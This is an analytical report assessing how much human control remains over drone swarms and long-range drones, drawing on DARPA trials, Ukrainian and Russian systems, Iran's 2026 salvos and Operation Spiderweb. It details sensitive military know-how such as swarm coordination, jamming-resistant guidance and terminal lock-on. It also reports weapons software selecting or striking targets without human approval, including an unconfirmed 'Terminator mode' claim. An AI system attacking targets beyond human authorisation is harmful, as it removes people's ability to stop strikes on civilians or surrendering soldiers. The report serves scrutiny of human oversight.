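An earlier DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), aimed to let aircraft continue a mission after people had lost contact with them. In 2018, DARPA announced tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft standing in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives. With communications and satellite navigation unavailable, the aircraft then worked together to find and engage targets in a simulated air-defence network, including targets that appeared during the mission.

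DARPA presented the tests as evidence that a group of aircraft could carry out a commander's intentions without live direction. The tests support that claim for the scenarios the testers set up, but they don't show that the commander controlled each attack. The commander had set the objectives beforehand, and when a new target appeared while the link was down, the software determined whether the target matched those objectives.

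An order to destroy one radar at a known site would leave the software little to decide, but an order to destroy the air defences in a valley would amount to mission-level authorisation, and nobody could correct a mistake until the link returned.

OFFSET's network failures left a commander unable to act. CODE's aircraft could continue without a commander, which makes them more useful in a war but removes a safeguard. An army could let aircraft that lose contact keep searching, but allow them to attack only targets that a person has already approved.

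### Demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

Companies and armed forces have since made more ambitious claims, usually with less detail about the people involved than the OFFSET teams provided. Auterion, a drone software company, announced a demonstration in which one operator struck three targets at once. This shows that software can coordinate several attacks so that they end together, but not that the operator made three decisions at once.

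An operator could study and approve the three targets one after another, then let the software time the drones' arrival. That would allow as much time for each target as a single-drone mission. But if a bus pulled up beside one target in the last few seconds, the operator would have to notice it while watching three places, and then stop the right drone. A demonstration on a range with no civilian traffic does not test this. Three targets is also within the number that people managed in the laboratory experiments, so the result is weak evidence about how an operator would handle a much larger swarm.

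Chinese state media made a much bigger claim in early 2026, that one soldier could control a swarm of 200 drones. Given OFFSET, there is no strong reason to doubt that one person could launch such a group and send it to an area. *GURU* also reports software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. But film of drones flying together can't show whether the soldier chose their targets, approved targets the software chose, or only told the swarm where to go.

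Under the assumptions in the earlier table of approval times, an operator with 200 drones would have 2.1 seconds for each target. The operator could therefore approve targets individually only if the drones found very few, or if the swarm were mostly scouts and decoys. Otherwise, control would have to mean authorising the mission as a whole.

In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a contest with $100 million in prizes for software that would let people direct groups of drones in plain language, including by voice. The announcement is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it does not show that any system works.

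Voice commands could save time, particularly for orders that now require a person to work through menus. But the RISE operator could already deploy a whole swarm with nine tactics, so giving orders did not limit the number of robots. Voice commands also would not shorten the time an operator needs to read a target's surroundings from a picture. Speech may even interfere with other work. The OFFSET commanders were already talking with colleagues, and found it tiring to switch between those conversations and the swarm.

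Spoken orders can also be ambiguous. If an operator says "attack the vehicles by the bridge", the software has to decide which vehicles count and how close to the bridge they must be. The operator keeps control of that choice if the software marks the vehicles on a screen and waits for approval. If it sends the drones immediately, the software has made part of the decision about targets, even though nobody intended it to.

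### From tasking robots to judging what they find

The OFFSET trials are good evidence that one trained person can task about a hundred robots if software assigns and steers them and other people keep them working. None of the trials or demonstrations shows that this person could judge a hundred targets. RISE's search results suggest how difficult that would be. In one run, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds.

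Many of those tags marked harmless things. A good display would hide most of these, but deciding which to hide is part of identifying targets. In RISE, a large outer tag might show only that something was a person, and a smaller tag inside it showed whether that person was friendly, hostile or harmless. A robot had to get closer to read the inner tag, and its software handled most of this without the operator. Real people don't carry an inner tag, so getting closer may not help the software, or anyone watching, tell who is hostile.

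A future exercise could test this without live weapons by using the planted errors suggested earlier. The organisers could replace some of the tags with actors and ordinary vehicles, mislabel some civilians as fighters, give the commander video from the robots, and count how many of these errors the commander caught with 5, 20 and 100 robots.

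## Combat reports of one operator using several drones

In the OFFSET trials, printed tags marked who was hostile. Drone operators in Ukraine have to judge that from video, and some now direct several armed drones at once. In the combat reports that give a number, no operator directs more than eight, far fewer than the hundred or so robots in the trials.

### Why armies want fewer people per drone

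Even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. If every flight needs its own pilot, that increase requires about twenty times as much piloting.

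Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia hunts drone crews. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, and that front-line units are at only 50 to 60% of full strength. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) gives jamming as another reason to rely less on pilots, because software can keep a drone flying when its link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that software can help crews who are tired, stressed or less skilled, and claims that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

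Richard Drake makes the fullest case for giving each operator more drones in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that cheap drones are of limited use while each needs its own operator, because an army can then use only as many as its people can attend to. Every extra drone adds a video feed and a set of decisions. Training an operator takes three or four weeks, and crews have to keep learning because the software and radios need updates every six to twelve weeks. Drake wants operators to set objectives and limits, such as an area to search, and leave routine flying and coordination to software. A small team could then work from a protected position with fewer antennas for the enemy to find.

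Ukrainian commanders and firms give similar reasons. Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of the armed forces, says in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that the main goal is to save soldiers' lives. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, talks of giving operators "a multiplier effect".

Drake's operators would still authorise each engagement, which also takes attention. His argument works best when several drones attack one target. In his example, one drone finds the target, another confirms it, a third strikes and a fourth jams or acts as a decoy. The operator directs four drones but makes only one decision about a target. If each drone found a different target, the operator would have to make four.

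The reduction in staff also depends on which jobs one person can do for several drones. Suppose five drones each have a team of six, including one pilot. If one pilot flies all five and nothing else changes, the total falls only from 30 people to 26. Automation can even add work. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, a drone unit, warns in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots takes more people.

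Controlling drones from farther away can protect pilots even if each drone still has its own pilot. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard unit that flies heavy bomber drones, controls them through satellite internet terminals from up to almost 40 miles (64 km) away. DroneXL (2026) reports that the unit lost 16 people in three years and credits remote piloting for the low figure. The Cipher Brief describes a similar near-term aim for Ukraine as a whole, with operators able to control drones from anywhere in the country. The shortage of people is therefore a better argument than pilot safety for giving one pilot several drones.

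### Swarmer

Swarmer, a Nasdaq-listed company founded in Ukraine, makes software that coordinates groups of drones. Much of the public information about its use in combat comes from a single Wall Street Journal report, summarised in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than 100 times, typically with three drones, and that other units had launched up to eight.

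A planner, a navigator and an operator run the group, whereas a conventional crew has nine people. With three drones, that is one drone per crew member, or three per operator if the planner and navigator are not counted. The nine would probably also have flown three drones, in which case Swarmer has cut the crew by two-thirds. Much of that reduction may come from sharing one planner and one navigator across the drones.

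Swarmer's drones fit the strict definition of a swarm because they exchange information and divide the attack among themselves. One drone scouts and plots a route for two bombers. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software determines when each bomber acts based on its distance to the target, battery charge and remaining munitions. The operator can abort the mission.

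It is harder to establish who approves the target. Serhii Kupriienko, then Swarmer's chief executive, explained that the operator designates a search area and, in Cherevko's summary, "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". This could mean that the operator waits for the scout to find something and then orders an attack on it, so a person approves the target. It could also mean that the operator gives the order in advance and the drones attack whatever the software finds, so the person approves only the mission. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, which stays close to the newspaper's text, is no clearer.

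Other accounts suggest that the operator normally approves each target. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, though it doesn't specify whether a person or the software marks them. The officer said, "You set the target and they do the rest." In blue News, Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive in 2026, says that either pilots attack by hand after the drones have flown to an area, or operators select targets and the drones attack them. Most of these accounts repeat either what the company said or the same newspaper report, so they are less independent than they look.

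Even if a person approves every target, one approval can cover repeated attacks. A common target is a trench, and each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs. The drones keep attacking until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed, so the operator doesn't decide again before each attack. If a soldier in the trench tried to surrender after the first bombs, the operator would have to notice and call off the remaining attacks.

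An order to abort might also arrive late, because the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, to protect them from interference. Unless abort orders are exempt, the operator may have to wait up to a minute to send one, or half a minute on average.

### Pasika

Sine Engineering's Pasika ("apiary") coordinates small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot usually flies by live video. MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a November 2025 Forbes article by David Hambling, describes how it works. The operator picks areas on a map and launches the drones, which fly there by themselves without colliding. The operator can then switch between their cameras, identify targets and choose which ones to attack. Terminal guidance made by other companies can steer the drone at the end of its flight.

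Sine's founders say this is not an autonomous swarm. The drones communicate with each other by radio and software does most of the flying, but a person still finds and approves the targets. The article also describes larger drones bombing buildings and firing positions that people have already located. A person chooses those targets too, but may not look at them again before the attack.

Pasika changes the pace of decisions as well as their number. If a pilot needs ten minutes to fly each drone to the front, they can attack at most six targets an hour, however quickly they choose them. With Pasika, the drones can already be circling near the front when the enemy appears, so the next attack can begin as soon as the operator picks a target. The operator can take longer to decide, but during an assault there is strong pressure to choose quickly.

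A Ukrainian operator known as Samosud told The Economist that Pasika was very effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. Such assaults also leave an operator the least time to check each target. His account doesn't include how long he spent on each one. In an assault across open ground, an operator may need only a moment to recognise the attackers, but could take longer to notice that one of them is wounded or surrendering.

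Sine claims that Pasika makes operations three to five times more efficient, but doesn't explain how it measured efficiency. If the measure is targets hit per operator, the gain could come from saving flying time, from spending less time on each target, or both. Only spending less time on each target would weaken human control.

Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine, says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. Sine has a module that flies a small drone to an observation point and back, so the pilot only has to turn the camera and can keep several drones in the air. This may improve control over strikes, because more cameras give the people choosing targets more information, provided someone has time to watch the footage.

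### Lasar's Group

By August 2026, Lasar's Group was assigning up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. Previously, a large raid needed a pilot for every drone. Targets can be 35 to 60 km from the launch point, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. According to Euromaidan Press, which drew on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, route-planning software now handles the journey, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

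The fan-out formula suggests that this leaves enough time. If "a few minutes" means four, each drone flies alone for about 50 minutes and needs the pilot for 4, which gives a fan-out of 13.5. Five drones would keep the pilot busy for 20 minutes of a 54-minute cycle, or 37% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance suffered in earlier experiments. Four minutes per target is also far more than operators took in the search-munition experiment.

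One pilot can control all five attacks only if the drones arrive one after another, and Euromaidan Press describes the bombing runs as consecutive. If all five arrived together, the last would have to wait 16 minutes or attack without the pilot.

The report doesn't say who finds the targets or approves them before the flight. But the pilot is connected to the drone at the end of the flight, so they can presumably see the target and call off the strike. Of the armed systems described here, this one is the clearest evidence that one person can direct several drones and still check each target before the strike. Range doesn't prevent this as long as the satellite link works.

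On the same assumptions, a pilot with one bomber makes about one strike an hour and a pilot with five makes five or six, so the pilot loses the quiet time between strikes. Over a long night, the extra decisions could tire the pilot or become routine. Sharing a pilot saves only part of the unit's labour. *Lasar's Group*, an article from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that the unit has 1,300 people and that 90 to 100 crews prepare drones each night, which is roughly 14 unit members per crew.

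### The defence ministry's cargo drones

*Multi-drone control* (2026), a November announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a similar division of work for deliveries. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off in turn and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

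The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. The ministry doesn't give the number of deliveries or how many drones each operator controlled, so the gain can't be converted into a ratio. Cargo is a sensible use for multi-drone control because supplies only arrive late if one drone has to wait while the operator handles another, and only a parcel is lost if the operator picks the wrong place.

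The same arrangement could carry weapons with little change to the flying. Whether people kept control would depend on the last few minutes of each flight. A person would still attend to every target if the operator took manual control of each drone, as the cargo operators do, but not to the targets of any flights that a busy unit let the software finish. The announcement is about deliveries and gives no evidence of either practice.

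### Israel in Gaza and Russia's V2U

The Economist credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021. Israeli forces used it to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. According to the article, it's unclear how the drones communicated, so it is hard to know whether they divided the work among themselves or people directed them separately. The article describes a search. It doesn't report how many drones each operator had or who approved any strikes that followed, so the case shows little about human control.

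According to the same article, each Russian V2U attack drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone, for example, might take the target with the highest priority and an orange one the next. If the second drone detects that the first one missed, it takes over that target. Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, also divides targets by priority when fired in a salvo.

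A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind may follow it. The consequences depend on how the list of targets was made. If people approved each target, a drone that attacks out of turn hits approved targets in the wrong order or attacks one of them twice. If people specified only types of target, the software also has to decide what belongs on the list, and nobody can easily predict which objects the group will hit.

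The Straits Times doesn't say which of these describes the V2U, or whether an operator watches the group. A drone that takes over from another has also classified the earlier attack as a failure. With conventional drones, a person usually makes that judgement before anyone strikes again.

### Numbers designed, tested and used

Companies' most impressive figures tend to describe what their software could do. The table separates those figures from reported use.

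| System | Designed for or planned | Tested | Used in war | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | 690; a test of 100 in preparation in 2025 | 25 | Usually 3, up to 8 | One operator, plus a planner and a navigator |
| Pasika | "Dozens" | No figure | "Small numbers" | One operator |
| Lasar's Group | No figure | No figure | Up to 5 | One pilot |
| Ukrainian defence ministry's cargo drones | No figure | No figure | Several, for cargo | One operator |
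| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| V2U | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

In combat, one operator usually flies one drone. Dividing Swarmer's 690 drones by its crew of three would give 230 drones per person, but nobody has reported a flight anywhere near that size.

A large number of drones in an attack doesn't prove that each operator controlled several. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow part of the front. The Economist suggests that swarms may have played a role. But several hundred pilots flying one drone each could have carried out the same strikes, and the people under attack can't see how many pilots there are.

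Radio networks and money seem to have limited these groups more than human attention has. Some Ukrainian analysts believe that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because networks that let so many drones share data are hard to build. Cherevko says that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for one that a pilot flies at night with some automatic guidance. These drones destroy themselves when used, so an army would pay the difference for each one.

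If networks improve and prices fall, the operator's time could become the limit. Swarmer's usual group has one scout for every two bombers. The company hasn't said a group of 100 would keep those proportions, but if it did, it would have about 33 scouts. If each scout found a position within the same minute, the operator would have less than two seconds to look at each position.

### Whether approval has become nominal

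The Cipher Brief argues that armies can keep human approval in name after it has stopped working in practice. When software flags more targets than people can review, and fighting moves faster than they can react, tired staff may "rubber-stamp" the recommendations. The article's main Ukrainian example is Avengers, the system that picks out enemy equipment from video feeds. This example is a good reason to worry about the people who validate targets for a whole army, but it is weaker evidence about drone operators. The article describes rubber-stamping in Ukraine as a growing risk and gives no count of how often it happens.

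The reported drone groups don't fit this description well. Swarmer's operator usually has one scout to watch, and the pilot in Lasar's Group has a few minutes for each strike. Pasika comes closest when an operator uses waiting drones against a massed assault. So approval may have become nominal in some parts of the war, but the reports of one operator using several drones don't show that a higher ratio caused it.

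The Cipher Brief also describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones. The army openly lets it do this without a person approving each interception. According to the article, waiting for approval during a large attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set in advance. This argument is persuasive when the targets are uncrewed weapons, because a wrong decision is much less likely to kill someone, although the interceptor would still have to avoid crewed aircraft. It doesn't apply to a drone that searches for soldiers in a trench.

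Companies reply that people still choose the targets. Fink says that his company doesn't want its systems to judge whether a target matters, and that "People should remain in control." Andriy Zvirko, Chulyk's co-founder, says that Pasika "doesn't automate combat". These statements match most descriptions of the two systems. But Fink's reason is partly that the technology can't yet be trusted with the decision, so it is unclear what Swarmer would do if the technology became trustworthy. Both firms also benefit commercially from reassuring foreign buyers, as they do from impressive figures for swarm size.

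Jaroslaw Ajniuk, the head of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, calls drone swarms "completely overrated" because they make a good science fiction story. He sees them as only one part of a much larger development. He wants "complete and massively scalable autonomy" and compares it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. His company already sells guidance that makes cheap individual drones more effective. If he is right, decisions about targets could pass to software in thousands of separate drones. The operator-to-drone ratio would not show this loss of human control, because each drone would still be counted as one drone with one operator.

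### How far to trust the reports

Nearly all the details come from companies that sell the systems or from armed forces using them in a war. Both have good reasons to exaggerate success and to hide failures from the enemy. Sine claims that Pasika has raised mission success rates but, for security reasons, doesn't share operators' feedback directly.

Reports disagree even on when Swarmer was first used in combat. Fink dates it to April 2024. Cherevko's summary from September 2025 puts the first use, for laying mines, about a year earlier, and The Economist reports a first success in September 2025. These may refer to different versions or missions. Reports also disagree on how widely swarms are used. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them "a battlefield staple", but in May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that they were still being tested. Tsvok's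 description is probably closer to the truth, since, secrecy aside, a ministry at war has little reason to play down a weapon already in wide use.

The accounts measure success in strikes, deliveries, efficiency and saved labour. None gives an error rate, the number of proposed targets that operators rejected, or the number of attacks they called off. The accounts also say almost nothing about harm to civilians, though there may be very little in a trench system that civilians left long ago. Attacks there can still hit the wounded, surrendering soldiers or the operator's own side, and a count of destroyed positions would include those strikes as successes.

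Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, call the staffing of uncrewed systems and the training of their operators "chronically under-researched". Without knowing how armies train an operator to supervise five drones, outsiders can't judge whether the operator has learned to doubt the software or only to keep up with it.

Serious exceptions to human approval may also stay secret for a long time. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar and that these killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Nobody has confirmed the claim, which became public only in June 2026, though the test reportedly took place around mid-2024. If it is true, at least one unit had already used drones without human oversight while companies and officials spent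 those two years assuring the public that people chose the targets.

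## Combat reports of long-range strikes

Pilots in Lasar's Group can look at a target 60 km away before they bomb it. Russia and Iran have sent most of their long-range drones much further, usually with nobody watching when they arrive. But some people have steered drones from thousands of kilometres away, so distance alone doesn't explain who keeps control.

### Drones sent to fixed coordinates

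In its basic form, Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, flies to coordinates that people load before launch. Army Technology's *While Iran's ballistic missile strikes decline* gives it a range of at least 2,000 km. It can fly so far partly because it needs no operator. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* explains that a munition steered by video usually reaches only a few tens of kilometres without a signal relay.

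According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the earliest Russian versions of the Shahed drone could not send their operators word of whether they had hit anything.

These drones also don't always hit the place that people chose. Ukraine jams satellite navigation and sends false signals that push drones off course. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. This protects the intended target, but a stray drone can come down on a house that no planner considered. Russia responded with antennas that resist jamming better, increasing the number of elements from four in 2023 to 16 in 2025. They make a drone more likely to hit what its planners selected, which increases human control but doesn't help the people at the target.

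### Iran's salvos of 2026

Iran launched such drones at the Gulf states and Israel after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 before the ceasefire of 7 April, and that defenders intercepted about 90% of them. Russia launched more than 10,000 at Ukraine in nearly the same period.

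CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones for 1 March. That figure may cover two days, because the total the United Arab Emirates published on 1 March also included 28 February. Butterworth-Hayes reports the Emirati count of 541 drones detected, 35 of which fell inside the country. The attacks, which also included missiles, killed three people.

No staff could have supervised 867 drones individually in flight, but fixed targets made that unnecessary. Planners could have chosen an oil terminal months earlier and assigned one or fifty drones to it. In a large salvo of this kind, the work falls on planners before launch, when they have more time than an operator with a queue of targets.

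Nobody could correct the plan once the drones were in the air. Important targets in the Gulf lie 100 to 300 km from the launch sites, a flight of 32 to 97 minutes at the Shahed-136's listed top speed of 185 km/h. A government that agrees to a ceasefire during that time can't stop drones that have no communications link. The Washington Institute reports about 137 drone strikes on the day of the ceasefire, but it doesn't give their times, so they may all have come before the agreement.

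The salvos also show that strikes can do great harm to civilians even when people choose every target. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counts 172 attacks on non-military sites between 28 February and 30 July, nearly half of them on energy facilities. Twenty-five of the attacks killed or injured people. ACLED doesn't separate drones from missiles. Iran and its allies hit some of the same refineries and airports repeatedly, which suggests that somebody chose them deliberately. More human control would not have prevented those attacks unless the people in control had wanted something different.

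The Washington Institute reports that after the first days, Iran moved from mass salvos at landmarks such as high-rise buildings to more selective strikes on fuel stores, radar sites and parked military aircraft. Planners can choose targets more selectively without gaining any control over the weapons after launch.

### Putting an operator back in the last minutes

Russia has added communications to the Geran drone. In November 2023, Ukrainians found one with a 4G modem taped to its tail, and by mid-2025 almost all Gerans carried modems with Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards. Luftlage finds no evidence that Russia has sustained live control of the drones over mobile phone networks. The modems probably transmit position, speed and altitude, so operators can track the drone but not direct it.

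The more important change came in the summer of 2025, when Russia began fitting drones with "mesh" radios, which let each drone relay signals for others nearby. Some Gerans circle to act as repeaters. If a drone also has a camera, an operator in Russia can watch live video, look for a target and redirect the drone. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Shahed Drones With Live Video Guidance at 150 km Range* cites a Ukrainian radio specialist who puts the limit of manual control at about 150 km.

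Luftlage's list of strikes fits that estimate. One of these drones hit the Turkish cargo ship *Cenk T* during attacks on Odesa on 12 December 2025. Ten days later, a Geran-2 reportedly struck a moving train about 80 km from the Belarusian border. Undated footage shows strikes on energy sites about 140 km from the nearest border. A drone flying to coordinates entered hours earlier would almost never hit a moving train, so the train strike is fairly good evidence that somebody was updating the target.

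An operator with live video can call off a strike when a bus appears, but can also attack a train or ship that the older drone would have missed. If someone was watching the *Cenk T* through the camera, they could have recognised it as a merchant ship and turned the drone away. In that case, the link gave them more control, and the strike is harder to excuse as an accident caused by outdated information.

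Some Gerans have become what CSIS describes, remotely piloted aircraft that can loiter and identify targets, but most drones in a large attack probably have not. CSIS reports that Gerans of every series had joined the radio network by early 2026, but a drone can relay its neighbours' signals even if it has no camera or nobody is watching its video. Luftlage lists unsolved problems: the video signal degrades each time another drone relays it, and it is uncertain how many drones the network can manage at once. The operator's ability to call off a drone may also depend on whether the drones behind it are still flying.

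Satellites could remove that dependence. The United States has put a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on LUCAS, its drone modelled on the Shahed. But the operator's link to the weapon then depends on a company. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that an approved list of terminals keeps Russian forces from using Starlink beyond the front line. Whoever manages such a list can presumably also prevent an operator from stopping an attack.

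### The raid on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several bases for Russia's long-range bombers. One base was 4,300 km from Ukraine and another was 1,800 km away. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the drone pilots were in Ukraine.

The drones were small FPV quadcopters that could fly little more than 10 km. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, lorries carried them to within 5 to 10 km of the bases, where the lorries' roofs opened by remote control. The control link was therefore hundreds of times longer than the flight, whereas the basic Shahed flies beyond the reach of any control link.

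The SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, put the number of drones at 117, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), and Janes quotes President Zelensky giving the same figure. This is a count of drones, not pilots. Malyuk said each operative was responsible for his own sector, but "operative" could mean a lorry driver's handler as easily as a pilot. The raid therefore provides no evidence of how many drones one person can control.

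Janes judges that pilots probably took manual control near the aircraft. It also quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence" along a planned route. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) gives a less dramatic account, in which ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept drones on course while pilots were briefly out of contact.

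Both accounts may describe the same thing, because an autopilot that follows a route doesn't choose a target. But Chatham House also mentions reports that the Ukrainians used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find the bombers' weak spots. If that software steered the drones that had lost contact, it may have chosen which bomber to hit and where to hit it. The software had little room for error on a military apron that planners had studied for months. Still, a pilot who had lost contact with a drone could not have called off its strike to spare someone refuelling the aircraft. It is also unclear how many drones were involved, since "some drones" could mean three or sixty.

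Ukraine's larger long-range drones show that a communications link isn't enough for human control if the operator can't see. CSIS interviewed an operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Before a mission, he receives a 15- to 20-page document with satellite images and a minute-by-minute plan. His target was more than 1,250 km away, and he steered the last part of the flight manually, often without video. An operator without video may be able to divert the drone, but would depend on someone else to tell him of a reason to do so.

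### Why jamming leads to terminal guidance

Short-range drones lose contact more often than the distance might suggest. Jakub Jajcay served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, flying drones at targets up to 10 km away. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. Hills and buildings also blocked the signal when a drone flew close to the ground. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let momentum carry it in. Nobody could call off the strike after that, so this loss of control predates targeting software.

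CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot's link to the drone tends to fail just before impact. Terminal guidance lets the pilot commit to the attack before that happens. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on live video, confirms it and locks on. Software then steers the drone to the target. By the time contact ends, the pilot has identified this particular object as a target and decided to attack it now.

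Once the software is following a target, the pilot can't decide what happens next. CSIS reports that the distance at which software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone needs 11 seconds to cover 300 metres, 36 seconds for 1 km and 72 seconds for 2 km. In 36 seconds, a lorry driving at 60 km/h travels 600 metres, perhaps from an open road into a village, and the software keeps following it without taking the village into account.

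A pilot who locks on early may still keep some control of the drone. If the pilot locks on at 1 km and the jammer reaches 300 metres, the link lasts about another 25 seconds. CSIS mentions that a VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections in that time. If the design also lets the pilot cancel the attack, only the last 11 seconds are unavoidably outside the pilot's control.

Other people may still be watching the target during the gap. Jajcay's pilots worked with a navigator who could usually see video from reconnaissance drones. If the attack drone was using terminal guidance, the navigator might see a bus pull up beside the target and have no way to stop the drone.

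Jamming also used to stop attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that most drones fall or drift off course when they lose their link. An armed drone falling at random is dangerous, but because of these failures, few drones completed an attack on a target that no one was still watching through their cameras. Terminal guidance lets some drones hit their targets after losing the link, and those strikes are based on what the pilot saw before contact ended.

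The software has since spread to longer flights. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that drones with terminal guidance have been attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front since the spring of 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones whose software takes over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyses video to identify military equipment. The pilot still chooses the target if the software only finds a vehicle the pilot has already picked, but the drone meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if the software chooses among the vehicles it detects.

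### Hit rates with and without it

Armies accept the gap in control because drones with terminal guidance appear to hit their targets more often. The published hit rates are often repeated but weakly sourced. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats an unnamed official's estimate for piloted drones. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company founded by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt.

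| Guidance | Hit rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 43% | Jajcay's count for one team, 2024–25 |
| Pilot | 30–50% | An official's estimate, 2024, in GZERO Media |
| Pilot | 10–15%, or 30–50% for the most skilled | Operators' estimates to CSIS, published in March 2025 |
| Software near the target | 70–80%, compared with 10–20% without it | Interviewees' estimates to CSIS, published in March 2025 |
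| Software near the target | Over 70% | The Bumblebee's maker, in DroneXL, January 2026 |

Only Jajcay describes counting. None of the figures comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check of the claim that terminal guidance makes success three or four times as likely. His team lost 31% of sorties to enemy jamming, about 3% to its own side's jammers and at least 3% to interference from other drones. About two-thirds of the remaining 63% hit. If software had saved every drone that lost its signal, and those drones had done as well as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. Software that also corrected pilots' mistakes could do better, so a rate of 70% or more is believable. But that would be an improvement of about 60 to 90%, so the claim depends on a comparison with crews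 who hit far less often than Jajcay's.

The sources also define a hit differently. Jajcay counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. CSIS's interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius", which is a worse standard for people near the target. None of the rates include information on who else was there. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, so some of the people still there may have been wounded and unable to fight.

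In September 2026, the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reported Ukrainian tests of drones that detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Systems from six of the seven companies passed. The entry gives no hit rate or error rate, so outsiders can tell little about how reliable the systems are.

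### Weapons that search for their own targets

Combat reports are scarcest for weapons that search for targets by themselves. It is unclear whether any army has fielded even the Harpy, the usual example, in an autonomous mode. Writing on the subject is often inconsistent. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, for example, says that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, then in the next sentence calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous".

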